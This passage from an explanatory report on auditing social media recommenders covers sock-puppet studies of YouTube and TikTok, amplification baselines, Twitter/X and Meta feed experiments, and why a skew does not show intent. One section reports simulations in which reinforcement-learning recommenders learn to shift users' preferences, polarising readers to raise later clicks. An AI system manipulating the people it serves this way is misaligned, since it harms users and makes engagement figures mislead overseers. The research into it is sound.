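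The puppets mostly received videos from their own side. The first video on the homepage was very right-wing for 65.5% of the very-right puppets and very left-wing for 58.0% of the very-left ones. Following the recommendations hardly made the videos more extreme. The average slant of the very right-wing videos shown to the very-right puppets rose from 0.77 to 0.79, and the equivalent figure for the very-left puppets went from −0.75 to −0.79. However, very right-wing videos became 37% more common for the very-right puppets by the end of the trail, with no comparable rise on the left.

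The team also counted recommendations from 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had placed in problematic categories. These channels' share of recommendations grew from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of the puppets encountered at least one. Even a small share can reach many accounts that keep watching. If each of 20 independent steps had a 2% chance of showing such a video, about a third of accounts would encounter at least one. The list was broad, covering socialist and religious conservative channels as well as QAnon, so a listed channel wasn't always an extreme one.

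These puppets had artificial histories and, as Haroon and colleagues acknowledge, accepted every recommendation. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes a study that used real people's histories. In autumn 2020, 527 YouTube users installed a browser extension and opened one of 25 assigned videos. Each then followed a fixed rule for 20 steps, such as always clicking the third recommendation. The rule removed users' own choices from the test but kept the personal histories YouTube was responding to.

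In one audit of YouTube, 14 of the 527 participants, or about 3%, ended up in a rabbit hole, which the researchers defined as recommendations that were both narrow and more partisan than 95% of all those in the study. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 1.6% to 4.4%. Recommendations also moved slightly to the right, whatever the participant's politics. Brookings notes that this could reflect the recommender or the videos available on YouTube.

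A 2023 study by Annie Chen and colleagues looked at what real viewers chose to watch. Haroon and colleagues quote its finding that many racially resentful people watched large numbers of videos from alternative or extremist channels, and that YouTube recommended more of them when they did. According to Brookings, these viewers reached the channels mainly through subscriptions and other channel features. This fits the counterfactual bots' result that heavy partisans watched more partisan videos than the recommender alone would have given them.

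### How the YouTube findings fit together

Bot audits test what the recommender can do with a given history and way of clicking, while studies of viewers measure how many people have that history and click that way. Suppose that 1% of a platform's million viewers have a far-right history, and that one in ten of those lets the recommendations run for 20 videos. If bots imitating them reach an extremist channel 40% of the time, the recommender leads 400 people there. The bot audit correctly reports a 40% risk for these viewers, but a panel of 1,000 viewers would probably include none of the 400.

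The two kinds of study are also useful for different purposes. A company needs the 40% figure to decide whether its recommender is safe for vulnerable users, but anyone asking whether YouTube explains a country's polarisation needs the figure of 400.

The difference between bots and real viewers explains only part of the disagreement. Some of the studies may also disagree because the recommender changed between them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested YouTube in 2019, YouTube then announced measures against conspiracy videos, and the Brookings participants used it in late 2020.

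### Telling feed drift from system change

Over a two-month audit, an account's feed can change both because the account has aged and because the platform has changed. Auditors can separate the two effects by starting new control accounts at intervals, with the same script, country and type of device.

Write Y(*a*, *d*) for the on-topic share that an account of age *a* receives on date *d*, where age 0 means just after conditioning. For an account that starts in January and runs for 60 days,

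Y(60, March) − Y(0, January) = [Y(60, March) − Y(0, March)] + [Y(0, March) − Y(0, January)]

Comparing an old and a new account on the same date measures feed drift. Comparing two new accounts on different dates measures changes on the platform, since the accounts' age can't explain the difference. Suppose a TikTok account gets 20% fitness videos when it is new and 50% in March, while an account created in March gets 30%. Then 20 points of the rise are drift, and 10 points come from something that changed on TikTok. In practice, the auditor needs several accounts of each kind.

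Baumann and colleagues started new bots seven times over the summer of 2024. The table gives the on-topic share for each bot.

| Start date | Two gaming bots | Two food bots |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | 53%, 55% | 37%, 38% |
| 12 June | 55%, 66% | 50%, 75% |
| 28 June | 65%, 64% | 65%, 49% |
| 7 July | 76%, 92% | 86%, 63% |
| 16 July | 85%, 92% | 59%, 71% |
| 26 July | 91%, 89% | 85%, 82% |
| 9 August | 85%, 78% | 66%, 64% |

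Bots that started in late July got far more videos on the topic they were programmed to like than bots that started in early June. All of them began with no history, so feed drift can't explain this. TikTok may have changed its recommender, the supply of videos may have changed, or the researchers may have adjusted their software. The team ran the gaming and food bots at the same time, so comparing them is still fair. If it had run the gaming bots in early June and the food bots in late July, it would have concluded that TikTok reinforces an interest in food much more strongly than one in gaming.

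An auditor using fresh accounts can detect a change in the feed but can't identify its cause. To tell whether the recommender or the supply of videos changed, the auditor also needs a separate count of what people were posting. A sudden change in many unrelated topics on the same day suggests that the platform changed the recommender, while a change in one topic after a news event suggests that the supply changed.

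A company can also run two versions of a recommender at once. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) describes a confidential TikTok document that Bloomberg obtained. TikTok had changed its recommender to stop users from repeatedly seeing harmful subjects, but it withheld the change from about 10% of users as a control group. One user in that group was a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. In his last two weeks he viewed more than 7,500 videos, 73% of them about sadness or personal struggles. An auditor with a single account would have had a 90% chance of missing the unchanged version. With ten accounts, the auditor would have had a 65% chance of seeing it on at least one, but that account would probably have looked like an outlier.

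### The same YouTube audit in 2019 and 2021

The best way to look for changes in a system over years is to repeat an old audit. In March 2021, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues repeated a study that Hussein, Juneja and Mitra had run in mid-2019, and reported the results in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2021). They reused the five conspiracy topics, the starting videos that were still available and the labelling scheme. A video scores 1 if it promotes the conspiracy theory, −1 if it debunks it and 0 if it is neutral or unrelated. The table shows the average score of the top recommendations after an account had watched conspiracy videos.

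| Topic | Mid-2019 | March 2021 | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.14 | 0.26 | No |
| Chemtrails | 0.05 | 0.03 | No |
| Flat earth | −0.16 | −0.15 | No |
| Moon landing | −0.08 | −0.32 | Better |
| Vaccines | −0.28 | 0.00 | Worse |

The overall average did not change significantly, moving from −0.07 to −0.04, although the team had expected an improvement because of YouTube's promises. On vaccines, debunking videos fell from 29% of the recommendations to 9%, and promoting videos rose from 1% to 8%.

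Tomlein and colleagues suspect that new videos caused most of the differences. The pandemic had led to a surge in vaccine videos, a single channel had posted many flat-earth videos, and searches for chemtrails returned a new Lana Del Rey song with the word in its title. The 2021 bots had also watched about 40 conspiracy videos when the team took these measurements, compared with 10 to 20 for the 2019 bots, so some of the apparent worsening could be feed drift.

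Drift is easier to see within the 2021 audit, where every bot followed the same script. Videos promoting 9/11 conspiracy theories rose from 14% of recommendations to 43% after the bots watched 40 such videos, then fell to 13% after they watched 40 debunking videos. For vaccines, the share rose from 2% to 13%, then fell to zero. The share didn't increase significantly for the other three topics, and search results didn't get worse for any topic.

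An earlier audit of TikTok by Boeker and Urman found that following a creator affected the feed most, but Mosnar and colleagues found in early 2025 that watch time did. The results may differ because TikTok changed its recommender, because Mosnar and colleagues changed the method, or because the website failed to register some follows.

### TikTok before and after its change of control

On 22 January 2026, control of TikTok's US operations passed to a joint venture with mostly American investors. Backstage's *Cracking the Code* reports that the new company planned to retrain the recommender on US users' data. Within days, users complained that TikTok was suppressing videos critical of President Trump and of the immigration agency ICE.

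Researchers associated with New York University checked these complaints in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026). They counted public posts from 1 to 29 January that contained certain keywords. Posts mentioning "ICE", "Trump" and "Epstein" fell almost to zero on 25 January, but so did posts mentioning "recipe" and "Oscar". The fall came three days after the change of control and coincided with a server outage that TikTok had reported. Posts about ICE and two people shot in Minneapolis recovered within about a day. Views of political and non-political videos followed the same pattern.

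The non-political keywords served the same purpose as control accounts, and they make large-scale political censorship an unlikely explanation. The researchers say they can't rule out the removal of a small number of posts or a change to the recommender. Total views don't show who saw a video or why, so the study couldn't test the complaint that "For You" feeds had become less political.

Showing that TikTok's feed changed after 22 January would take matching accounts from before and after that date. Pecher and colleagues ran accounts in September 2025 and in January 2026, but the two groups began with different videos, so a difference between them wouldn't show that TikTok had changed. Researchers could repeat two earlier measurements. *TikTok’s recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) describes 381 runs of sock puppets in three states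 over 27 weeks of 2024. Guinaudeau (2025) drew large random samples of US TikTok videos in October 2024 and October 2025, and found that politics made up about 1% of what people posted and 3% of what they watched. A new sample could show whether that ratio has changed, and running the 2024 script with new sock puppets could show whether TikTok's recommendations have changed.

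## What audits have found about amplification

Guinaudeau's samples of US TikTok, in which politics made up about 1% of what people posted and 3% of what they watched, already contain a simple measure of amplification. An auditor divides the content's share of the recommended feed by its share under a baseline:

amplification = share of the recommended feed / share under the baseline

A ratio above 1 means the recommender gives the content more exposure than the baseline would. For politics in those samples, the ratio is about 3.

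The choice of baseline can decide the answer. Suppose that a topic takes up 6% of a recommended feed.

| Baseline | Topic's share under the baseline | Amplification | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 3% | 2 | The effect of ranking posts and adding some from strangers |
| All uploads | 2% | 3 | How far exposure exceeds supply |
| Model that predicts exposure from engagement | 8% | 0.75 | Whether the topic gets more exposure than its popularity would explain |

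All three ratios are correct, so a critic could truthfully report that the platform triples the topic's exposure, and the company could truthfully reply that the platform reduces it by a quarter.

Each baseline also has its own bias. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, and its contents depend on whom the user follows, which the platform's suggestions have influenced. The pool of all uploads includes huge numbers of videos that hardly anyone would watch, so almost anything popular looks amplified. An engagement model treats whatever holds attention as neutral, so comparing the feed with it will hide the problem if the complaint is that ranking by engagement promotes anger.

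A large ratio can still mean few extra posts, as with the toxic posts on X. A topic that grows from 0.1% to 0.4% of the feed is amplified fourfold, but that adds only three posts per thousand.

### Ranked and chronological feeds on Twitter

When Twitter (now X) introduced its ranked home timeline in 2016, it randomly assigned a control group of users to keep the chronological version. This group, which had nearly two million daily active accounts, gave Twitter an unusually good baseline. In 2022, Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, most of whom worked for Twitter, published a comparison of how many users with each timeline saw posts by elected legislators from seven countries between April and August 2020.

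In six of the seven countries, all but Germany, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada, it raised the Conservatives' reach by 167% and the Liberals' by 43%. But the researchers found no significant link between an individual politician's party and how much ranking amplified that politician, so the result describes parties as groups.

Users were assigned at random, so differences between them can't explain the gap. But the algorithm still had some influence on the control feeds, because people with ranked timelines reposted what the ranking had shown them, and those reposts appeared in chronological feeds. The experiment also didn't show why the right's posts spread further.

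Smitha Milli and colleagues published a smaller audit in 2025, which they ran without the company's help. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected posts from each user's ranked feed and from the chronological feed of accounts that user followed. Of the political posts in the ranked feeds, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feeds, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Both were about 1.2 times as common among political posts in the ranked feeds.

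The researchers also asked participants which posts they wanted to see. People slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but not the political ones. Their answers provide another baseline, and compared with it, the ranked feed had too much angry politics. Reordering the posts by these preferences reduced anger and hostility, but may also have reinforced echo chambers, because people tended to reject posts from the other side.

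Huszár's experiment covered far more people than Milli's audit, but it measured only who saw which politicians' posts. Milli's audit examined the tone of the posts and what readers thought of them, but its participants were paid volunteers using the website over a few weeks.

Later work on X, including the persona-driven audit, found a similar lean to the right. Nature Asia (2026) summarises an experiment with US users in the summer of 2023, in which the algorithmic feed showed more conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets. Gault (2026) reports on a study that found X's algorithm promotes posts meant to provoke anger and affects Democrats more.

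### TikTok during the 2024 US election

TikTok's main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so an auditor can't get a baseline by switching the ranking off. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) instead compared accounts with opposite politics. If TikTok treated the parties alike, Republican accounts should see about as much Republican content as Democratic accounts see Democratic content.

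Each week for 27 weeks, from 30 April 2024 until just after the election, the team started 21 new accounts on 21 Android phones. They used false GPS coordinates and private servers to make the phones appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Nine accounts imitated Democrats, nine imitated Republicans, and three in Georgia had no political history. The team registered every account with an age between 22 and 24. They reset all the phones to factory settings before the next week.

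To condition their feeds, the partisan accounts first watched up to 400 videos from channels supporting one party, for a minute each. After a pause, they scrolled through the "For You" feed for six days, watching ten videos an hour for up to ten seconds each. They treated every recommended video the same way, so their later feeds reflect how TikTok responded to the first day's viewing. This is an advantage over audits where accounts keep liking videos that match their script.

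The team attempted 567 runs and kept 323. (The preprint mentions 381 in one place, but its analysis also uses 323.) TikTok banned some accounts, others lost their connection, and the Texas phones were offline for weeks from late July. The researchers matched Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week, and dropped pairs with fewer than 150 recommendations. They counted an equal number of recommendations for each account in a pair so that longer runs wouldn't dominate the results. What the lost accounts would have seen remains unknown.

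Ibrahim and colleagues report that, across more than 280,000 video recommendations, Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the other side than Republican accounts did. Three language models labelled each video from its transcript, and the study used the majority label.

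These figures are probably percentage points. The table shows simple averages of the state-by-state figures in the preprint *TikTok’s recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*. The accounts without a political history ran only in Georgia.

| Political videos that | Democratic accounts | Republican accounts | No political history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Democrats | 14.4% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
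| Attack Republicans | 22.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| Support Democrats | 14.3% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| Support Republicans | 3.0% | 15.3% | 6.1% |
| Take no side | 45.7% | 35.9% | 68.6% |
| *Political share of all labelled videos* | *28.9%* | *25.2%* | *3.8%* |

When the table's rows are added together, videos from an account's own side made up 55.9% of political videos for Republican accounts and 36.9% for Democratic ones, a gap of 19 percentage points, or 51% in relative terms. For videos from the other side, the gap is about 9 points, and the Democratic share is more than double the Republican one. The published figures of 11.5 and 7.5 are much closer to the percentage-point gaps than to the relative ones, but still smaller, perhaps because the team averaged over matched pairs or weeks, whereas the table averages over states.

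The table also shows that the asymmetry comes from videos attacking a party. Republican accounts saw about as many videos supporting their own party as Democratic accounts did, but they saw far more attacks on the other party. Democratic accounts saw far more attacks on their own party than Republican accounts did. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's own account of the project, describes anti-Democratic videos as the largest driver of recommendations that crossed party lines. TikTok mostly gave these accounts criticism of Democrats, so a headline saying that it promoted Republicans would be misleading.

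For Democratic accounts, the opposing content was concentrated in immigration, crime and foreign policy. In the preprint, 59% of the partisan foreign-policy videos shown to these accounts took the Republican side. For Republican accounts, the opposing content was concentrated in abortion, but only 25% of the partisan abortion videos they were shown took the Democratic side. Democratic accounts also received 27% of the recommendations of videos from Trump's own channel, while Republican accounts received 15% of the recommendations of videos from Harris's.

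Both Republican and Democratic accounts got more partisan feeds as the election approached. On a scale from −1 (all political videos lean Democratic) to 1 (all lean Republican), feeds for Republican accounts in Texas averaged 0.23 in May and 0.44 in October, while those for Democratic accounts there went from 0.02 to −0.20. The team used new accounts every week, so drift within an account's feed can't explain the trend. Either TikTok changed its recommender or creators posted different videos, as they very likely do during a campaign.

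The conditioning may be a weak point. Ibrahim and colleagues matched Democratic and Republican channels by followers and likes, but the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders. TikTok may be better at finding similar videos for someone who watches a popular commentator than for someone who watches a member of Congress.

Three details suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Democratic accounts received slightly more political videos overall, so TikTok had clearly detected their interest in politics. They had also watched more conditioning videos on average, because some Republican channels had too few videos. Among the political videos shown to accounts with no conditioning, 24% leaned Republican and 7% leaned Democratic. However, these accounts saw very few political videos, and their feeds may simply have reflected what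 creators were posting.

The team also surveyed 1,008 US TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely to report seeing more content they agreed with. This only weakly supports the audit, because the questions covered the twelve months from March 2024. Trump won the election and returned to office in that period, so pro-Trump videos might have become more common under any recommender.

### Whether engagement explains the TikTok skew

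If Republican videos were more popular, a recommender that ignored politics would still show more of them. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this explanation with 48 models. Each model randomly drew videos the accounts had already seen, giving more weight to those that scored higher on a measure such as likes, comments, shares, plays or the channel's followers. The team then compared the political balance of each draw with that of the real recommendations.

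The real recommendations had a skew of 0.204, meaning the Republican share of political videos was about 20 percentage points higher than the Democratic share. In the preprint, the models predicted skews from about −0.08 to 0.04, and most leaned slightly Democratic. Public popularity, measured this way, explains little, if any, of the gap.

However, the pool contained only videos that TikTok had already chosen to show these accounts. A better test would draw from everything TikTok could have shown them. The pool's partisan balance is also unclear. One model drew from it almost at random, giving videos from verified channels a weight of 0.55 and all others 0.45, and predicted a Democratic lean of about 0.05. Yet the distinct partisan videos recommended to the accounts included 2,535 that leaned Republican and 1,844 that leaned Democratic, so a nearly random draw from them should lean Republican.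 The pool may have included the conditioning videos, of which the Democratic accounts watched more, but the preprint doesn't explain the difference. If the conditioning videos or something similar made the pool lean Democratic, the models would overstate how much of the skew is not explained by popularity.

The most important omission is watch time, which only TikTok can see. Mosnar and colleagues found in early 2025 that it was the strongest signal on TikTok, and it can diverge from likes. For example, Democrats might watch a video attacking their party for 25 seconds because it annoys them, and a video praising it for 15, but like only the second. A recommender that maximised watch time would then show them more of the attacks, and an auditor who could see only likes couldn't explain why.

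Total engagement is also the wrong measure because a recommender predicts how one particular user will respond, while a video's like count adds up the responses of everyone who saw it. Ibrahim and colleagues partly addressed this by classifying up to 200 comments per video. If Democrats were especially drawn to Republican videos, those videos should have received a larger share of comments from the opposing side than Democratic videos did. The share was slightly smaller, 10.3% compared with 13.4%, though the difference was not significant. After controlling for opposing comments and other measures, the odds that a recommendation came from the other side were still 2.8 times as high for Democratic accounts as for Republican ones. But commenters are a small and unusual part of an audience, and someone can watch an attack video to the end without writing anything.

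The team also calculated how strongly a hidden measure would have to favour Republican videos to explain the skew. The best combination of comments, likes, plays and shares explained 5.7% of it, and a hidden measure would have to favour Republican videos 9.4 times as strongly as that combination did. For likes alone, the multiple was 98. These multiples are weaker evidence than they seem because the starting gaps were tiny. On a scale from 0 to 1, Republican videos were ahead by 0.0009 on likes, and 98 times that is about 0.09. A gap of that size in a hidden measure such as average watch time is not obviously implausible.

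The main results cover only videos with transcripts, which made up 23% of the different videos recommended. To check for bias, students watched random samples of 2,000 videos without transcripts from the feeds of each party's accounts. A smaller share of these were political than in the transcribed set, and the partisan mix of the political ones did not differ significantly. This is reassuring, but the check has limited power when political videos are rare. If 4% of a sample were political, the comparison would depend on 80 videos, some of which took no side.

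The adjusted result therefore suggests that the public counts of likes, plays, shares and comments probably don't explain the skew, though engagement as TikTok measures it still might. Biswas, Sabet and Lin (2025), in *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, analysed 51,680 political videos and found that toxic and partisan ones consistently attracted more engagement. It's therefore plausible that a recommender trained on engagement would favour attacks, but this doesn't explain why attacks on Democrats would do so much better than attacks on Republicans.

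### An apparent shadow ban on TikTok

Creators often suspect the opposite of amplification, a *shadow ban*, in which a platform reduces the reach of their posts without telling them. A 2026 audit tested for shadow bans on TikTok by recording the view counts of 2,753 videos every hour. The videos came from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three topics: US immigration enforcement, Trump, and Israel and Palestine. The researchers divided views by the number of followers to compare large and small accounts.

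In a test that pooled all 556,946 hourly readings, one side appeared to get less reach, and the probability of such a gap arising by chance was below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. In a comparison of accounts, the gap disappeared on all three topics. The pooled test had treated each account as roughly 8,300 independent observations, even though a video's view count at noon is nearly the same as its count at eleven. The same clustering problem affects sock-puppet feeds, but it is much more extreme here.

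The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The side that looked suppressed had larger accounts, and on Israel and Palestine it posted mostly in Arabic. A video in Arabic may reach fewer US viewers whatever its politics.

Videos critical of Trump and videos supporting Palestinians did earn more engagement per view than the opposing side's videos. The researchers conclude that a more engaged audience describes their data better than a suppressed one, but they acknowledge that higher engagement doesn't rule out suppression. These videos did about as well as expected compared with the other side's reach, but their engagement might have warranted more reach than they got. For these 67 accounts, the audit rules out moderate or large suppression relative to the other side's reach. It doesn't rule out small effects, or suppression relative to the reach that the videos' engagement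 would predict.

### Russian and Kyrgyz videos on YouTube

Most audits of amplification concern American political parties, but *Empire Amplifier* began with parents in Kyrgyzstan who worried because their children were picking up Russian from YouTube and speaking less Kyrgyz. Research assistants at a university in Bishkek, the capital, labelled the languages in 10,741 videos that YouTube had returned in searches or recommended to sock puppets.

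The audit used several baselines. The researchers searched for equal numbers of Russian and Kyrgyz terms, so equal treatment would have produced a rough balance between the languages. YouTube returned more Russian results, and the imbalance was greater for terms related to children's interests. For recommendations, the researchers compared new accounts with accounts that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons. The accounts that had watched the cartoons were likely to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than the new accounts.

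YouTube may have responded to the cartoons more than to the language. If most cartoons available in the region are in Russian, an account that watches Kyrgyz cartoons will get more cartoons, and therefore more Russian. Comparing the recommendations with the supply of children's videos in each language would test this. The results were similar in Bishkek, where both languages are common, and in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian, so YouTube did not seem to adjust to the local language.

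Even if supply explained all the Russian content in the feeds, the parents would still have the problem they described. They were comparing the feeds with ones in the language their children had asked for, much as Milli's participants compared their feeds with what they wanted to see. The team found some ways to reduce the share of Russian, such as having parents and children share a device.

The researchers also repeated the audit in Algeria, expecting that French might have the role there that Russian had in the earlier audit. YouTube most often recommended recitations of the Quran. An auditor can count languages in any country, but someone has to judge which imbalances matter, and the team decided that it couldn't interpret this result without knowing what Algerians were worried about.

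### Why a skew does not establish intent

Suppose that two video apps show Democratic users the same number of videos attacking Democrats. On the first app, an engineer has added a rule that boosts these videos. On the second, nobody has written a rule about politics, but the recommender has learned that people watch these videos for longer. An auditor using sock puppets would record the same feeds on both apps and couldn't tell from them which app had the rule, however many accounts the auditor added.

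Ibrahim and colleagues accept this limit. Yasir Zaki, one of the researchers, said the study "documents a pattern in outcomes, not intent" (Dolan, 2026, *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*). The skew could have come from a deliberate choice, a recommender responding to what people post and watch, or both.

The other audits give reason for caution about guessing a motive from the direction of a skew. Twitter's ranking favoured the right in 2020, more than two years before Elon Musk bought the company, so the same lean under his ownership is not good evidence that he ordered it. YouTube recommended Russian-language videos to Kyrgyz children, although it is an American company with no evident interest in spreading Russian.

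An outside audit can still strengthen or weaken particular explanations. If a skew disappears when the auditor accounts for the supply of content, no hidden political rule is needed to explain it. A sudden skew across many topics suggests an update, though the update may have had another purpose. Establishing intent requires evidence of what the company's staff knew and chose, such as internal messages, records of the options they tested, or code that treats some speakers differently. The earlier versions of X's code that gave Musk's posts special treatment are evidence of this kind, and they show that treatment more directly than any set of feeds could.

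## Whether recommenders change the people who use them

Audits of drift and amplification measure what feeds contain, not whether feeds change the people who read them. Reinforcement learning makes that second question more pressing, because a system that maximises later reward can increase that reward by changing what its users like.

### How changing a user can raise later reward

A user's preferences don't appear in the logs, but they determine how she responds, so they are a hidden part of the state an RL recommender acts on. Suppose it can show her one item now and another later. Item A is a comedy clip that suits her present taste and doesn't change it. Item B introduces a political feud. She likes it slightly less than the clip, but it makes her want to see more about the feud.

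| Item shown now | Reward now | Reward later | Total if only the present counts | Total with a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.15 |

A short-sighted system picks A. A system with a discount factor of 0.9 picks B, because 0.8 + 0.9 × 1.5 is more than 1 + 0.9 × 1. The choice flips at a discount factor of 0.4, where both items are worth 1.4.

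The recommender needs only data in which people click more after seeing B, and the calculation doesn't refer to their preferences. They might click more because B changed their taste, or because it ended on a cliffhanger. The calculation shows that an incentive can exist, but not that people's tastes change this easily or that any real system has learned to change them.

### Two simulations of preference change

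*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023; preprint 2021) calls this behaviour *user tampering* and tests for it on simulated readers. A program recommended 30 political articles in a row from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources, and earned a point for each click. The "strong left" reader began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Crucially, the simulation assumed that articles from the opposing side made partisan readers more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. The program had to learn this from clicks alone, using Q-learning, a standard RL method that estimates the long-term value of each action.

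With partisan readers, the program used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify which side they were on. It then mostly recommended articles from the other side, which they seldom clicked. In the second half it switched to articles from their own side, which they now clicked more often. Recommendations did not change the centrist reader's tastes, and the program mostly gave that reader centrist articles.

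A rough calculation shows why this increases total clicks. Each time the program shows the strong-left reader a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one, it loses an average of 0.3 clicks at her original click rate. If seven right-wing articles raised her click rate on left-wing ones from 40% to 75%, the program would lose about two clicks while showing them and gain about five over the last 15 recommendations.

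The result depends heavily on the assumption that only opposing articles change a reader, and always in the same direction. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this assumption on studies of real social media users but call their version greatly simplified. More surprisingly, they found that a crude comparison program earned similar rewards by recommending ten articles at random and then sticking with the most-clicked source. Training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy even though it brought little extra benefit.

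Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, isolated the effect of the time horizon by training a short-sighted recommender and a long-horizon one with the same algorithm. Their simulated users gradually adopted preferences that suited what they expected to see. The researchers also made users with certain preferences more predictable, so that a recommender could get more engagement from them. Both systems drove users towards one such set of preferences, the long-horizon one strongly and the short-sighted one less so.

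The table gives average total engagement per user, using three sets of preferences to value the items users chose. The last column is for a long-horizon system that the team penalised for moving users away from the preferences in the lower two rows.

| Preferences used to value the items | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
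| Those users started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system did best when judged by the tastes users had at the time, but the items they chose under it had no value when judged by the tastes they started with. A company's engagement figures correspond to the top row, so its engineers could mistake a change in their users for an improvement in their product.

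Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which an RL system would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences. They also write that nobody had measured how much manipulation occurs in practice. The two simulations show what an RL recommender can learn if changing people is easy and profitable, but neither is evidence about any platform.

### Switching the ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

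The largest experiments on real users took place during the 2020 US election, when Meta worked with outside academics to alter the feeds of people who had agreed to take part. Princeton SPIA, where lead author Andrew Guess works, describes the main one in *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Guess and colleagues randomly gave some of the 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users in the study a chronological feed for three months, while the others kept the usual ranking.

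People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the apps. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds and exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. But the researchers found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

In one experiment, removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds left participants' political attitudes unchanged, though they knew less about the news afterward. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that cutting content from politically like-minded sources by about a third in 23,377 users' feeds had no measurable effect on eight attitudes.

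These large, randomised experiments make it unlikely that changing the ranking for a few months would have noticeably reduced polarisation among participants. They are weaker evidence that the ranking had never affected anyone. The project's leaders, quoted in UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms in 2020 Election* (2023), suggest that three months may have been too short, that people had already used these platforms for years, and that they get information elsewhere.

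Randomising individuals also misses any effect that reaches everyone. If ranking rewards angry posts, politicians may write more of them, and people with chronological feeds will read those posts too. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, the paper on Milli's audit of Twitter, makes this criticism of the Meta experiment. In Milli's study, people felt worse about their political opponents after reading posts the algorithm selected than after reading a chronological feed. But she asked about each post as people read it, so her results don't show whether the feeling lasted.

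### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook's ranking had changed during the experiment. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures, some intended to make untrustworthy news less visible. The users who kept the ranked feed were the control group, so the changes altered the baseline for the researchers' comparison.

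Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% drop, and if it applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranking would have had a share only about 22% lower:

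1 − (1 − 0.409) / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.22

That probably overcorrects, because the drop began about six weeks into a three-month experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently, and comparing the weeks before and after an election also picks up other changes in the news. Still, Bagchi and colleagues give good reason to doubt that Facebook's ordinary ranking suppresses misinformation as much as the original figure suggests.

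Their criticism affects the findings about attitudes less directly. The control group probably had a cleaner feed than usual for a little over half of the experiment, so switching off the ranking may have had less effect than it would have at another time. Nobody has shown that switching off the ordinary ranking would have changed attitudes.

Guess and colleagues published a reply. They had cautioned in their original paper that replacing Facebook's ranking with something other than a chronological feed might have given different results, but that caveat doesn't cover a change in the ranking itself. Courthouse News reported that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming. Wagner had earlier praised the studies as rigorous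 but warned that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

The academics had registered their plans in advance, but platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues note that a company could therefore adjust its ranking to look better if it knew it was being studied.

### Switching the algorithm on at X

An experiment that only switches a recommender off can miss changes the recommender has already caused. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching the algorithm both on and off, without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, the team randomly assigned US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 participants. About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand,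 so the team could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on by assigning some of that group to the algorithmic feed.

The table compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. Figures are in percentage points, with 95% intervals where the researchers gave them.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
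| Calls the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |
| Follows a political activist | +2.3 (−0.1 to 4.8) | −0.7 |

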